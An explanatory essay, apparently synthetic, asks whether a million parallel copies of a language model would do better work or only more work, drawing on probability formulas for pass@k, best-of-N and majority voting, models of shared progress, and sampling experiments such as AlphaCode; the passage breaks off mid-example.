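# Would a million parallel copies of a language model produce better work, or only more of the same?

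## What the question means

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for using them to continue a piece of text. The weights stay the same after training, and anyone who has the file can load it onto as many computers as they can pay for. Companies already run many copies at once, giving each person using a popular model a separate running copy, or instance. More recently, companies have begun to assign many instances to one task. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other instances, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to pursue goals together.

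There are closer to three questions than one in asking whether a million copies of a language model would do better work than a single copy, or only more work. People who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions.

### How one model runs as many copies

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, and none of them is the original. A company may be able to run a million copies on the processors it used to train the model. Suppose it trained the model on 24,000 processors, and each can generate 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one) across all the copies it serves. If one copy needs 40 tokens a second to work at a good pace, those processors could run 24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 copies, or 1.2 million. The true figure for a given model may be much lower, because copies on one machine can share the weights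 but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. On long tasks, memory can run out well before processing power does.

Cost is also a barrier, though perhaps a temporary one. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

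If a model simply named the next word, every copy with the same prompt would write the same answer. Instead the model gives each possible next token a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random in proportion to them. It adds that token to the text and repeats the whole procedure. The formula is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is a setting called the temperature. Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Halve the temperature and the favourite rises to 87 per cent; double it and the favourite falls to 51. As the temperature approaches zero the favourite wins every time and the copies write the same text, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware that can tip a near-tie.

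Small differences between copies grow, because each token a copy samples becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. If two copies had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing at each step, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of still matching after 100 tokens. But two copies can word a proof quite differently and rely on the same false step. The quality of the work depends on diversity, meaning difference in substance, whereas random sampling makes only differences in wording nearly certain.

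Copies differ more when they work as agents, taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. One copy may open a paper that another never finds, or run a program that fails and save a note about why. A user can also make copies differ on purpose by giving them different prompts, roles or parts of the problem. These differences are all in each copy's context (the text it can currently read) or in files it has saved, and the weights don't change.

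The contents of that memory are also data, and Genewein and colleagues point out that a user can duplicate them without loss. After one copy has spent a day exploring a problem, a user can make a thousand copies that all remember that day's work. The members of a human team can't all start with one person's memory. But the thousand copies also start with any mistakes the first one made.

### Three meanings of "better"

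Let Q(n, b) be the quality of the result when n copies each use a budget b, measured in tokens, money or running time. A claim that many copies do better work can mean any of the following.

- Better than one attempt: Q(n, b) > Q(1, b). The best result from a thousand copies beats what one copy produces in one go. The thousand copies have spent a thousand times as much, so this is a low bar.
- Better for the budget: Q(n, b) > Q(1, n × b). The crowd beats one copy that runs n times as long. If the copies form a team, exchanging messages or results as they work, the team should also beat independent copies, which cost the same in total and never see each other's work.
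- Out of reach of a single copy: Q(n, b) > Q(1, B) for every budget B that anyone could in practice afford, or wait for.

Speed is separate from quality. If many copies produce in an hour the same work that one copy would produce in six weeks, getting it sooner may be very valuable, but the work is no better.

An example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some lemma in one attempt out of 200, each attempt takes an hour, and a proof checker (a program that verifies every step) can identify the valid proofs. If the attempts are independent and 1,000 copies make one attempt each, at least one succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a single attempt. Yet a single copy that makes up to 1,000 attempts in a row has the same chance of success, uses at most the same amount of compute, and finishes after about 200 hours on average.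 If it can learn from its failures, it may even do better than the 1,000 copies. If the proof depends on an idea that the model never produces, even a million copies will fail.

If the task is to come up with a premise for a short story instead of proving the lemma, even the gain over one attempt is doubtful. One premise in a thousand may well be far better than the typical one, but no program can check a premise, so someone or something has to find it among the other 999.

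Human groups can do more work than one person, and they can also do new kinds of work. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person in it. The hospital can do this because its staff trained in different specialities. Copies of a model all had the same training, so they seem to resemble the ten therapists, unless different prompts, tools and experience can make them specialists. Genewein and colleagues judge that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, and that AI teams often gain efficiency by working in parallel.

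### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform every present-day organisation across many general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, this form is especially good at tasks that can be broken into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia. It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

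A million copies of a language model form a collective, so the question is whether they could do what a quality superintelligence does. Bostrom's answer is partly yes. He argues that the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) differ in what they can do directly, but any of them could in time produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A million copies that cannot solve a problem might still build a better model that can.

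According to the guide's notes, a single system of comparable speed should do at least as well as a collective at any task, because a collective needs a task that splits, loses effort to communication, and cannot finish any one piece of work as quickly. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things and approach problems differently, but one fast system could also try different approaches at different times. This argument seems right, but it doesn't cover cases where no such fast system is available. Anyone can rent a thousand copies of a model today, but they cannot make one copy run a thousand times faster.

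Bostrom's illustration of the collective form doesn't fit copies of a model well. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with so many people that, at a rate of one Newton or Einstein for every 10 billion, 700,000 such geniuses would be alive at once. MegaEarth would have these geniuses because people vary in their genes, upbringing and education. Copies of one model differ only through random sampling and what they have since read or done. If these differences are small, a million copies of a model with middling mathematical ability will not include a genius.

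Some readers doubted the MegaEarth argument even for people. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argued that the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1800 while the number of recognised major advances has not, because the scientific community cannot absorb or even notice most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Nobody there had data that could settle the matter. Noticing good work is a practical problem with copies, since a million of them can write far more than anyone will read.

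### The optimists and the sceptics

The phrase that optimists quote most is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic published in October 2024. Amodei imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in January 2026 and asked readers to picture 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel winner. (He allows for groups of copies with extra training in particular tasks. Strictly speaking these would no longer be copies, since their weights would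 differ.)

Amodei imagines many copies of an exceptional mind, and his reasoning about biology depends on the mind being exceptional. A tiny number of researchers, often the same ones, make most of the field's major discoveries, which suggests to Amodei that skill matters more than random search. He thinks that many more talented and creative researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. In his account, having more researchers helps mainly because many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. His argument does not imply that a million copies of an ordinary mind would make these discoveries.

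Other optimists assume less about how capable each system is. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence, which they define roughly as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Because their claim combines numbers with speed, it is not evidence that numbers alone would be enough. They also consider it an open research question how much copies with different prompts or contexts can gain from working together.

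The broadest version of the optimistic case starts from human history. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview of June 2025, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown pointed out that prehistoric people were anatomically identical to us but built no nuclear reactors. The difference, he argued, is thousands of years in which billions of people cooperated, competed and built up a civilisation. He called today's AIs "the cavemen of AI" and said that billions of them working together over a long period could go far beyond what they can do now. On this argument, the copies need not be geniuses, but they must keep what they find and pass it on, which a million copies that start afresh each morning would not do. Brown also thinks that extra effort helps only above some minimum of ability. His example is a pigeon, which could think about chess for a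 thousand years and get no better at it. He was talking about thinking time, but the same limit presumably applies to adding copies.

The futurist Ramez Naam, a sceptic, argued in October 2026 that adding agents is useful for solving problems faster but much less useful for solving harder ones. On harder problems, he argued, the gains shrink quickly as a team grows and may stop altogether. He agrees that a country of geniuses would be extraordinary, but notes that the premise depends on each citizen being a genius. The number of AI researchers in a run does not measure what the additional ones contributed. Naam concedes that the data are thin and that the returns may change.

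There are two further reasons for scepticism. Copies with the same training may share the same blind spots, in which case the millionth attempt fails where the first one did. And if one copy does produce a better idea, it helps little unless the copies can recognise it as the best. An optimist can reply to the first point that a model learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so the same weights may be able to produce many ways of thinking, given the right prompts, though this needs to be measured.

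The two sides have moved closer together on some points. Understanding AI reported that after OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, Brown gave the multi-agent method less than a tenth of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest. The two sides still disagree about whether working faster leads to new abilities. In AI research it plausibly does, because agents that run many experiments at once may help make the next model more capable, even though they don't become more capable themselves. But the experiments still take time to finish, and Brown does not expect AI research to speed up a hundredfold any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold speed-up.

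### What each kind of evidence can show

Probability theory gives the exact gain from many attempts if they are independent, but it cannot establish whether they are. Experiments with independent copies and a reliable checker measure the gain over one attempt, chiefly in mathematics and programming, where such checkers exist. Tests of self-ranking, in which copies of a model judge the model's own output, show how much of that gain remains without a checker. Comparing the ideas of many copies shows whether the thousandth adds anything to the first hundred, though a new idea need not be a good one. The most direct evidence on whether many copies are worth the expense comes from comparing teams, independent copies and one long-running copy on equal budgets. Large runs in mathematics and science can show that many agents did something nobody had done before, but rarely that so many were needed.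 According to Understanding AI, OpenAI does not know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well as its 10,000, because running thousands of agents is so expensive that it has not made the comparison. Economic estimates of how progress grows with the number of researchers come closest to the scale of a million, but they rely on analogy with human research or extrapolation from much smaller teams.

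## What probability theory says about many attempts

Probability theory gives the exact gain from many copies, given a few assumptions about how their attempts behave. One assumption is that a checker looks at every attempt and always finds the best one. Real checkers sometimes miss it, so gains calculated this way are upper limits.

### Finding a rare success

Some attempts simply pass or fail, such as a proof that a proof checker accepts or rejects. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and because the probabilities of independent events multiply, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one of them therefore succeeds with probability

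coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers also call this pass@k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the formula and point out that on any single problem the chance of total failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If 100 attempts cut that chance to a third, 200 cut it to a ninth.

When p is small, coverage depends almost entirely on the product k × p. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million copies give a product of 1 and coverage of about 63 per cent, while three million give about 95 per cent. If p is one in a trillion, a million copies have only about a one-in-a-million chance of at least one success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) includes a proof that coverage never exceeds k × p, so a million independent copies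 can multiply one copy's chance of success by at most a million.

Returns diminish, as the sceptics argue, but they diminish slowly when success is rare, which is the case most favourable to using many copies. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the hundred-thousandth copy adds about 90 per cent as much to the overall chance as the first did, and the millionth adds 37 per cent as much.

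Is there anything that a model could never produce, however many copies ran? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, allow for a hard core of problems with p = 0. No number of attempts solves these, so coverage across a whole set of problems levels off at the share outside the core. In principle a language model's hard core is close to empty. The formula that turns scores into token probabilities uses an exponential, which is always greater than zero, so at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of positive numbers is positive. It follows that the model could write any text that fits within its length limit, including a proof that nobody has found yet. (There are exceptions. Many services discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, and computers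 round extremely small probabilities to zero.)

This guarantee is weak, because a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would also give every 1,000-token proof a positive probability, namely 10^-5,000. The size of p is what matters. For a real model, p is the total probability of all the texts that the checker would accept, and there may be an enormous number of ways to write the same proof. The model can therefore have a good chance of proving a lemma even though any particular wording is extremely unlikely.

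The limit on the quality a model can reach is therefore practical, not logical. If each attempt takes an hour, a million copies would need about 114 years to make a trillion attempts. This limit rises as computing costs fall. If they keep falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the money that pays for a million attempts today would pay for a trillion in ten years, even with the same model. Improving the model can raise the limit much faster. Suppose a proof needs ten separate insights and the model has a one in ten chance of finding each, so p is 10^-10. Doubling the chance of each insight raises p about a thousandfold, which helps as much as running a thousand times as many copies.

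It is also hard to tell whether p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is very small or zero. A million failures in a row are good evidence that p is below about three in a million (at 95 per cent confidence), but they are not enough to tell whether it is 10^-7, 10^-12 or zero.

### The best of many scores

Most work is better or worse, and doesn't simply pass or fail. Keeping the highest-scoring of N attempts is called best-of-N. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the mean. The expected score of the best attempt is then

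μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, calculate a_N from the integral

a_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

in which φ is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below z. The right-hand column of the table applies the result to a test on which a single copy averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10.

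| Independent copies (N) | a_N | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 99 |

The first ten copies add 15 points, and the last 999,000 add 17. For large N, a_N grows roughly as √(2 ln N), though this formula runs somewhat high and gives 5.3 for a million copies. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that each further unit of score requires multiplying the number of attempts, and that the multiplier keeps rising. Four copies are enough to put the expected best one standard deviation above the mean. Reaching four standard deviations takes about 18,000 copies, and reaching five takes about two million.

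Raising the mean score, by contrast, raises the expected best score by the same amount at every N. If a new model scores one standard deviation higher on average with the same spread, 10,000 copies of it do as well as a million copies of the old one. Extra spread helps more as the number of copies grows. With a million copies, increasing the spread by a fifth helps about as much as raising the mean by one standard deviation, though it does almost nothing for a user who runs one copy.

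All this depends on the upper end of the distribution, because the best attempt comes from there. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the same formula but assumes only that the upper tail is normal. Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents, all copies of the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B, on each of 12 long tasks. On one task, which involved classifying the nodes of a graph with machine learning, the agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. For a normal distribution with those values, the formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100, and the measured figure was 81.5.

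The formula fails badly on two other tasks. When agents wrote fast code for a graphics processor, their scores clustered just below a ceiling near 12. The formula predicts 15.5 for the best of 100, but the best measured score was 11.8. When agents placed advertisements on a grid, some runs failed. Those failures increased the standard deviation without improving the good runs, so the formula predicts about 107 on a scale that stops at 100. The best measured score was 77.3. Extrapolating a bell curve from 100 copies to a million is likely to produce errors of this kind, and probably larger ones.

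Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, covers the general case. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains that the maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types of distribution. Roughly, the type depends on whether the scores have a light tail like the normal curve's, a heavy tail or a cap.

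- With a cap, extra copies soon have nothing left to gain. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten averages 91 and the best of 1,000 averages 99.9. Going from there to a million copies adds less than a tenth of a point.
- With a heavy tail, extra copies keep paying. If the chance of a score above x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the expected best grows as the cube root of N, so a thousand times as many copies produce a best result ten times as good.

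Much of the optimistic case for simply running more copies therefore depends on whether the value of a model's ideas has a heavy tail. Amodei observes that a tiny number of scientists make most major discoveries, which suggests a heavy tail among people, but this is weak evidence about how much one model's repeated attempts vary.

### What copies have in common

If copies share blind spots, as the sceptics fear, their results are correlated. That correlation comes from the difficulty of each problem for the model, which is the same for every copy. Once the model, the prompt and the problem are fixed, separate attempts are independent, because the software makes separate random draws for each. Bay and Yearick checked this with records of a small Llama model that had attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each, in each of five sessions. On a given problem, the correlation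 between attempts from the same session, beyond what the problem's difficulty explained, was 0.0007. When they pooled the problems, the correlation was about 0.40, because attempts at an easy problem tend to succeed together and attempts at a hard one tend to fail together.

The coverage formula is right for any one problem, but it needs that problem's own p. Using an average p over many problems overestimates coverage. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in half of a set on any attempt, and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 1 per cent, which the formula turns into 63 per cent coverage from 100 copies. The true figure is 43 per cent, and it can't exceed 50 per cent however many copies are run.

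Less extreme mixtures also slow progress. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Halving that share takes about twice as many attempts, whereas on a single problem, a fixed number of extra attempts halves the chance that it is still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when very small values of p are common enough that their density near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^−b. At b = 0.3, halving it takes about ten times as many attempts.

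Scored work has a similar correction. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two copies across problems: 0 if one score carries no information about the other, and 1 if they always match. If all pairs of copies are equally correlated, each score splits into a shared part and a private part:

score of copy i = μ + σ × (√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × e_i)

W is a standard normal draw that is the same for every copy, and e_i is an independent standard normal draw for copy i alone. Picking the best copy means picking the largest e_i, because W adds the same amount to all of them. Since W averages zero, the expected best score is

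μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × a_N

With ρ = 0.5, the square root is 0.71, so the crowd loses 29 per cent of its gain. On the test with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of a million copies now averages 84, compared with 99 if their scores were independent. About 2,000 independent copies would do as well as the million correlated ones, and about 56 would do as well as a thousand. As a rough rule, N correlated copies do as well as N^(1−ρ) independent ones, which at ρ = 0.5 is the square root of N, although the exact figures are a little higher. Adding copies also cannot average away the luck in the shared part, W. On a problem where W is one standard deviation below average, the million copies' average best score falls from 84 to about 77.

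Under the normal model, making the copies deliberately unlike one another can improve the expected best score only slightly over that of independent copies. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a proof that the expected maximum of N normal scores is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, whether or not they are independent. For a million copies, that limit is 5.3 standard deviations, compared with an expected maximum of 4.9 for independent copies. Different prompts can remove a shared weakness, and they can help further if they raise the average or widen the spread of each copy's scores. Arranging for the copies to avoid each other's answers adds little beyond that.

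Without a perfect checker, a group can still choose an answer by voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. His jury theorem states that if each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. The chance approaches certainty because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches 60 per cent as the group grows, and 60 per cent is a majority.

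The theorem requires both independence and competence, and it is hard for copies of a model to satisfy both at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still have correlated votes, because the same evidence, concepts and methods shaped their judgements. Copies of a model share all three. Considering a single question at a time can restore independence, but competence may then fail, because on some misleading questions each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 101 independent voters each have a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority has only a 2 per cent chance.

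A majority vote among enough copies is right on the questions where one copy is usually right, and wrong on the rest. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time overall. If it is right 60 per cent of the time on every question, the vote is almost always right. If it is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 30 per cent on the other half, the vote is right on only 50 per cent of them, worse than a single copy. Yet on each question in that second half, at least one copy almost certainly gives the right answer, and a reliable checker could find it.

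Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply the same split into shared and private parts to votes. They show that an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is one voter's accuracy and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a position on the bell curve. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5 the result is 36 per cent, so an infinite crowd improves on one voter's 40 per cent error by only four points. Real copies seem to be more alike than that. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of checking task, and when they sampled one model several times, the median correlation on this scale was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's near-zero figure for repeated attempts at one problem: the draws are independent, but on most questions the model has such a strong leaning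 that they come out the same.

Even different models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on a legal test, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. That last figure is weak evidence of the group's ability, because when a question has only a few possible answers, one of many guesses is likely to be right. With four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

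### Passing on progress

So far each copy has had to do the whole task itself, but the mathematics changes if copies can build on each other's partial results. Suppose a task has two stages. Copy A would need one day for the first stage and nine for the second, while copy B would need nine days for the first and one for the second. Working alone, each takes ten days. If A hands its result to B after the first day, B finishes the second stage the next day, and the whole task takes two days.

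*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to a task that needs m improvements in order, with k copies searching for them. If the copies don't share what they find, the finishing time is the smallest of their k total times. If they do share, it is the sum of the shortest times at each stage. The finishing time with sharing is never longer, and with many stages it is usually far shorter, because each stage needs only one fast copy and it can be a different copy each time.

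Their model makes several further assumptions. A checker confirms every improvement as soon as a copy finds it. Passing the improvement on takes no time, and every copy can use it. The difficulty of a stage doesn't depend on how the team reached it. After each handover, the copies again search independently. Each copy finds the next improvement at a constant average rate λ, however long it has been looking.

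One copy then needs m/λ on average for the whole task, and a team needs m/(kλ). Now set a deadline at a fraction α of one copy's average time, with α between 1/k and 1, so that the deadline is tight for a single copy and comfortable for the team. Park and colleagues prove that

chance that the team finishes in time ≥ 1 − exp(−m × I(kα))

chance that any of k independent copies does ≤ k × exp(−m × I(α))

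where I(a) = a − 1 − ln a, which is positive for every positive a except 1. As the number of stages grows, the team's chance approaches 1 exponentially fast and the independent copies' chance approaches 0 exponentially fast, although both groups use the same number of copies for the same time. With ten copies, 20 stages and a deadline at a fifth of one copy's average time, the team succeeds at least 99.7 per cent of the time. The ten independent copies succeed less than once in a million.

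A simpler version needs only the coverage formula. Suppose a task has five stages and a deadline of five periods. In each period, a copy can attempt only the stage it is on, with a 1 per cent chance of clearing it.

An independent copy with a 1 per cent chance of clearing each stage must succeed five times in a row, which has probability 0.01^5, or 10^-10. With 1,000 independent copies, the chance that at least one clears all five stages is about one in ten million. If the 1,000 copies work as a team and share every checked success, the chance that at least one clears the current stage in a given period is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996 per cent, and the chance that the team clears all five stages in five periods is 99.98 per cent.

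The exponential gap is in the chance of meeting a tight deadline, and the gap in finishing time is smaller. With no deadline, the fastest of the 1,000 independent copies would typically finish after about 70 periods, so sharing makes the work about 14 times faster. More copies can't get the team below five periods, because the stages come in order. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit in parallel computing.

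Park and colleagues offer the model as a teaching device, not a description of how real agents behave, and they test communication separately by experiment. Some of its assumptions matter much more than others. If the task has only one stage, or if the checker can judge only the finished work, team members have nothing to pass on and the team does no better than independent copies. If the checker approves a mistake, every member builds on it.

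The members also have to keep searching in different ways after each handover. Park and colleagues model herding by treating k copies as a smaller number of groups, each repeating a single search. In the five-stage example, if the 1,000 copies amount to 100 distinct searches, the chance of finishing on time falls from 99.98 per cent to 10 per cent. If they amount to ten, it falls below one in 100,000. Herding is a serious worry for copies of one model, because they start out alike and become more alike when they all read the same message.

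Where the assumptions do hold, sharing can make a nearly impossible problem solvable. A million copies that each make one attempt at a problem with p = 10^-12 have about one chance in a million of solving it. Suppose the solution has two halves, a copy finds each half once in a million attempts, and a checker can confirm the first half by itself. If the copies share the first half once it is confirmed, each round of a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance of finding the half they are working on, so they need about three rounds on average to find the whole solution, even though the model is no better than before.

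A single copy could do the same if it saved each confirmed half, and it would need about two million attempts on average. In Park and colleagues' model, one copy that runs k times as long as a team of k has exactly the same chance of finishing. Under these assumptions, a team can greatly outdo independent copies on an equal budget, but a single copy would eventually reach any result the team could. A problem of this kind is out of a single copy's reach only if the copy would take longer than anyone can wait, or if the assumption of a constant rate is false. That assumption would be false if a copy that had worked on a problem for weeks got stuck in its own line of thought, while a copy that started fresh from the same partial result did not.

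## Experiments with independent copies and a reliable checker

Most large experiments with independent copies have used programming and mathematics problems, because a program can easily check the answers. These experiments measure how rare a model's successes are, which calculations from probability theory require as an input.

### A million attempts at a programming problem

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs for each programming contest problem. Each problem came with a few example inputs and outputs, while the judges kept a much larger set of tests hidden. AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem and had to choose them without seeing the hidden tests.

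To make the attempts differ, the researchers asked for half the programs in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. They discarded every program that failed the examples, which removed about 99 per cent but could still leave tens of thousands. They ran the remaining programs on extra inputs written by another model, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. Programs in a large group are likely to be correct, because correct programs tend to behave alike while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

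The table gives the percentage of problems that two AlphaCode models solved, one with 9 billion weights and one with 41 billion.

| Programs per problem | 9 billion | 41 billion | 41 billion, with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 21.0 |
| 10,000 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 100,000 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

Without grouping, generating a thousand times as many programs nearly doubled the larger model's score. Grouping helped about as much as generating ten times as many programs, since 100,000 programs with grouping matched a million without it. The last tenfold increase added only 2.4 points to the best system's score. If every further tenfold increase added the same, solving half the problems would take about four trillion programs per problem. Li and colleagues found that better models gain more from each tenfold increase, and they suggest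 improving the model as a way to avoid needing so many programs.

Running the copies in parallel made AlphaCode faster but did not improve its answers. A version with about a billion weights wrote 4.74 programs a second on one of Google's AI chips, so one chip would need about two and a half days to write a million. A contest lasts about three hours, so the system needed many chips at once.

### Ten thousand attempts with small models

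AlphaCode's results depend on two abilities, writing a correct program and picking it out. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured only the first in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used coverage, as defined earlier, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. They made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs, and programming contests (CodeContests). They also made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software.

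| Model | Task | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% |

The SWE-bench result was the most striking at the time, because the best system solved 43 per cent of those problems in a single attempt. Weak models could beat much stronger ones if they had enough attempts and a test suite to identify a correct solution. The Pythia models were the exception, as even 10,000 attempts did not help them. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

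Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, because the researchers had no program to check the reasoning on the mathematics sets and only compared final answers with an answer key. They read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found valid reasoning in over 90 per cent. That is reassuring for a fairly capable model on easy problems, but it is weak evidence about Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose 57 per cent on MATH probably includes many lucky guesses. Luck is less of a problem in software, but the test suites for 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same program.

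Several attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model and solve more problems. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39. But many attempts with a small model don't always beat fewer attempts with a large one. When Brown and colleagues compared two Llama models using the same amount of compute, the small one had higher coverage on both mathematics sets and on formal proofs, while the large one was almost always better on programming contests.

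Brown and colleagues fitted their results with the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants, both negative, that differ by model and task. The curve fits most of the results well, though not those for formal proofs. Drawn through Gemma-2B's two figures in the table, it predicts coverage of about 23 per cent from a million attempts.

### A hundred attempts with current agents

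In 2024, an attempt was usually one reply. A current agent can spend many hours on an attempt, so even a hundred attempts are expensive. In the 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, each of 100 agents had 12 hours to improve its solution and could run the scoring program any number of times, so they used 1,200 agent-hours on each task.

Independent copies brought the largest relative gain on the task where single agents did worst, which was writing a piece of mathematics in a form that a proof checker accepts. A single Qwen3.8-27B agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100, and the best of 100 agents scored 19. But on every task, the first 20 agents brought at least 60 per cent of the gain from about 100.

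Stronger models gained less from extra runs. GPT-5.6-sol's scores were high and varied little between runs, so further runs added little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the top score after a few attempts on tasks that were easy for it. As models improve, the benefit of extra copies should therefore shift from today's tasks to harder ones, where successes are still rare.

### Extrapolating to a million

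Brown and colleagues found that failures, averaged over many problems, shrank roughly as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the Pythia records on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that failures on each individual problem shrank exponentially, as the coverage formula predicts.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 1 in 10 for half of the problems, 1 in 100 for a quarter, 1 in 1,000 for an eighth, and so on.

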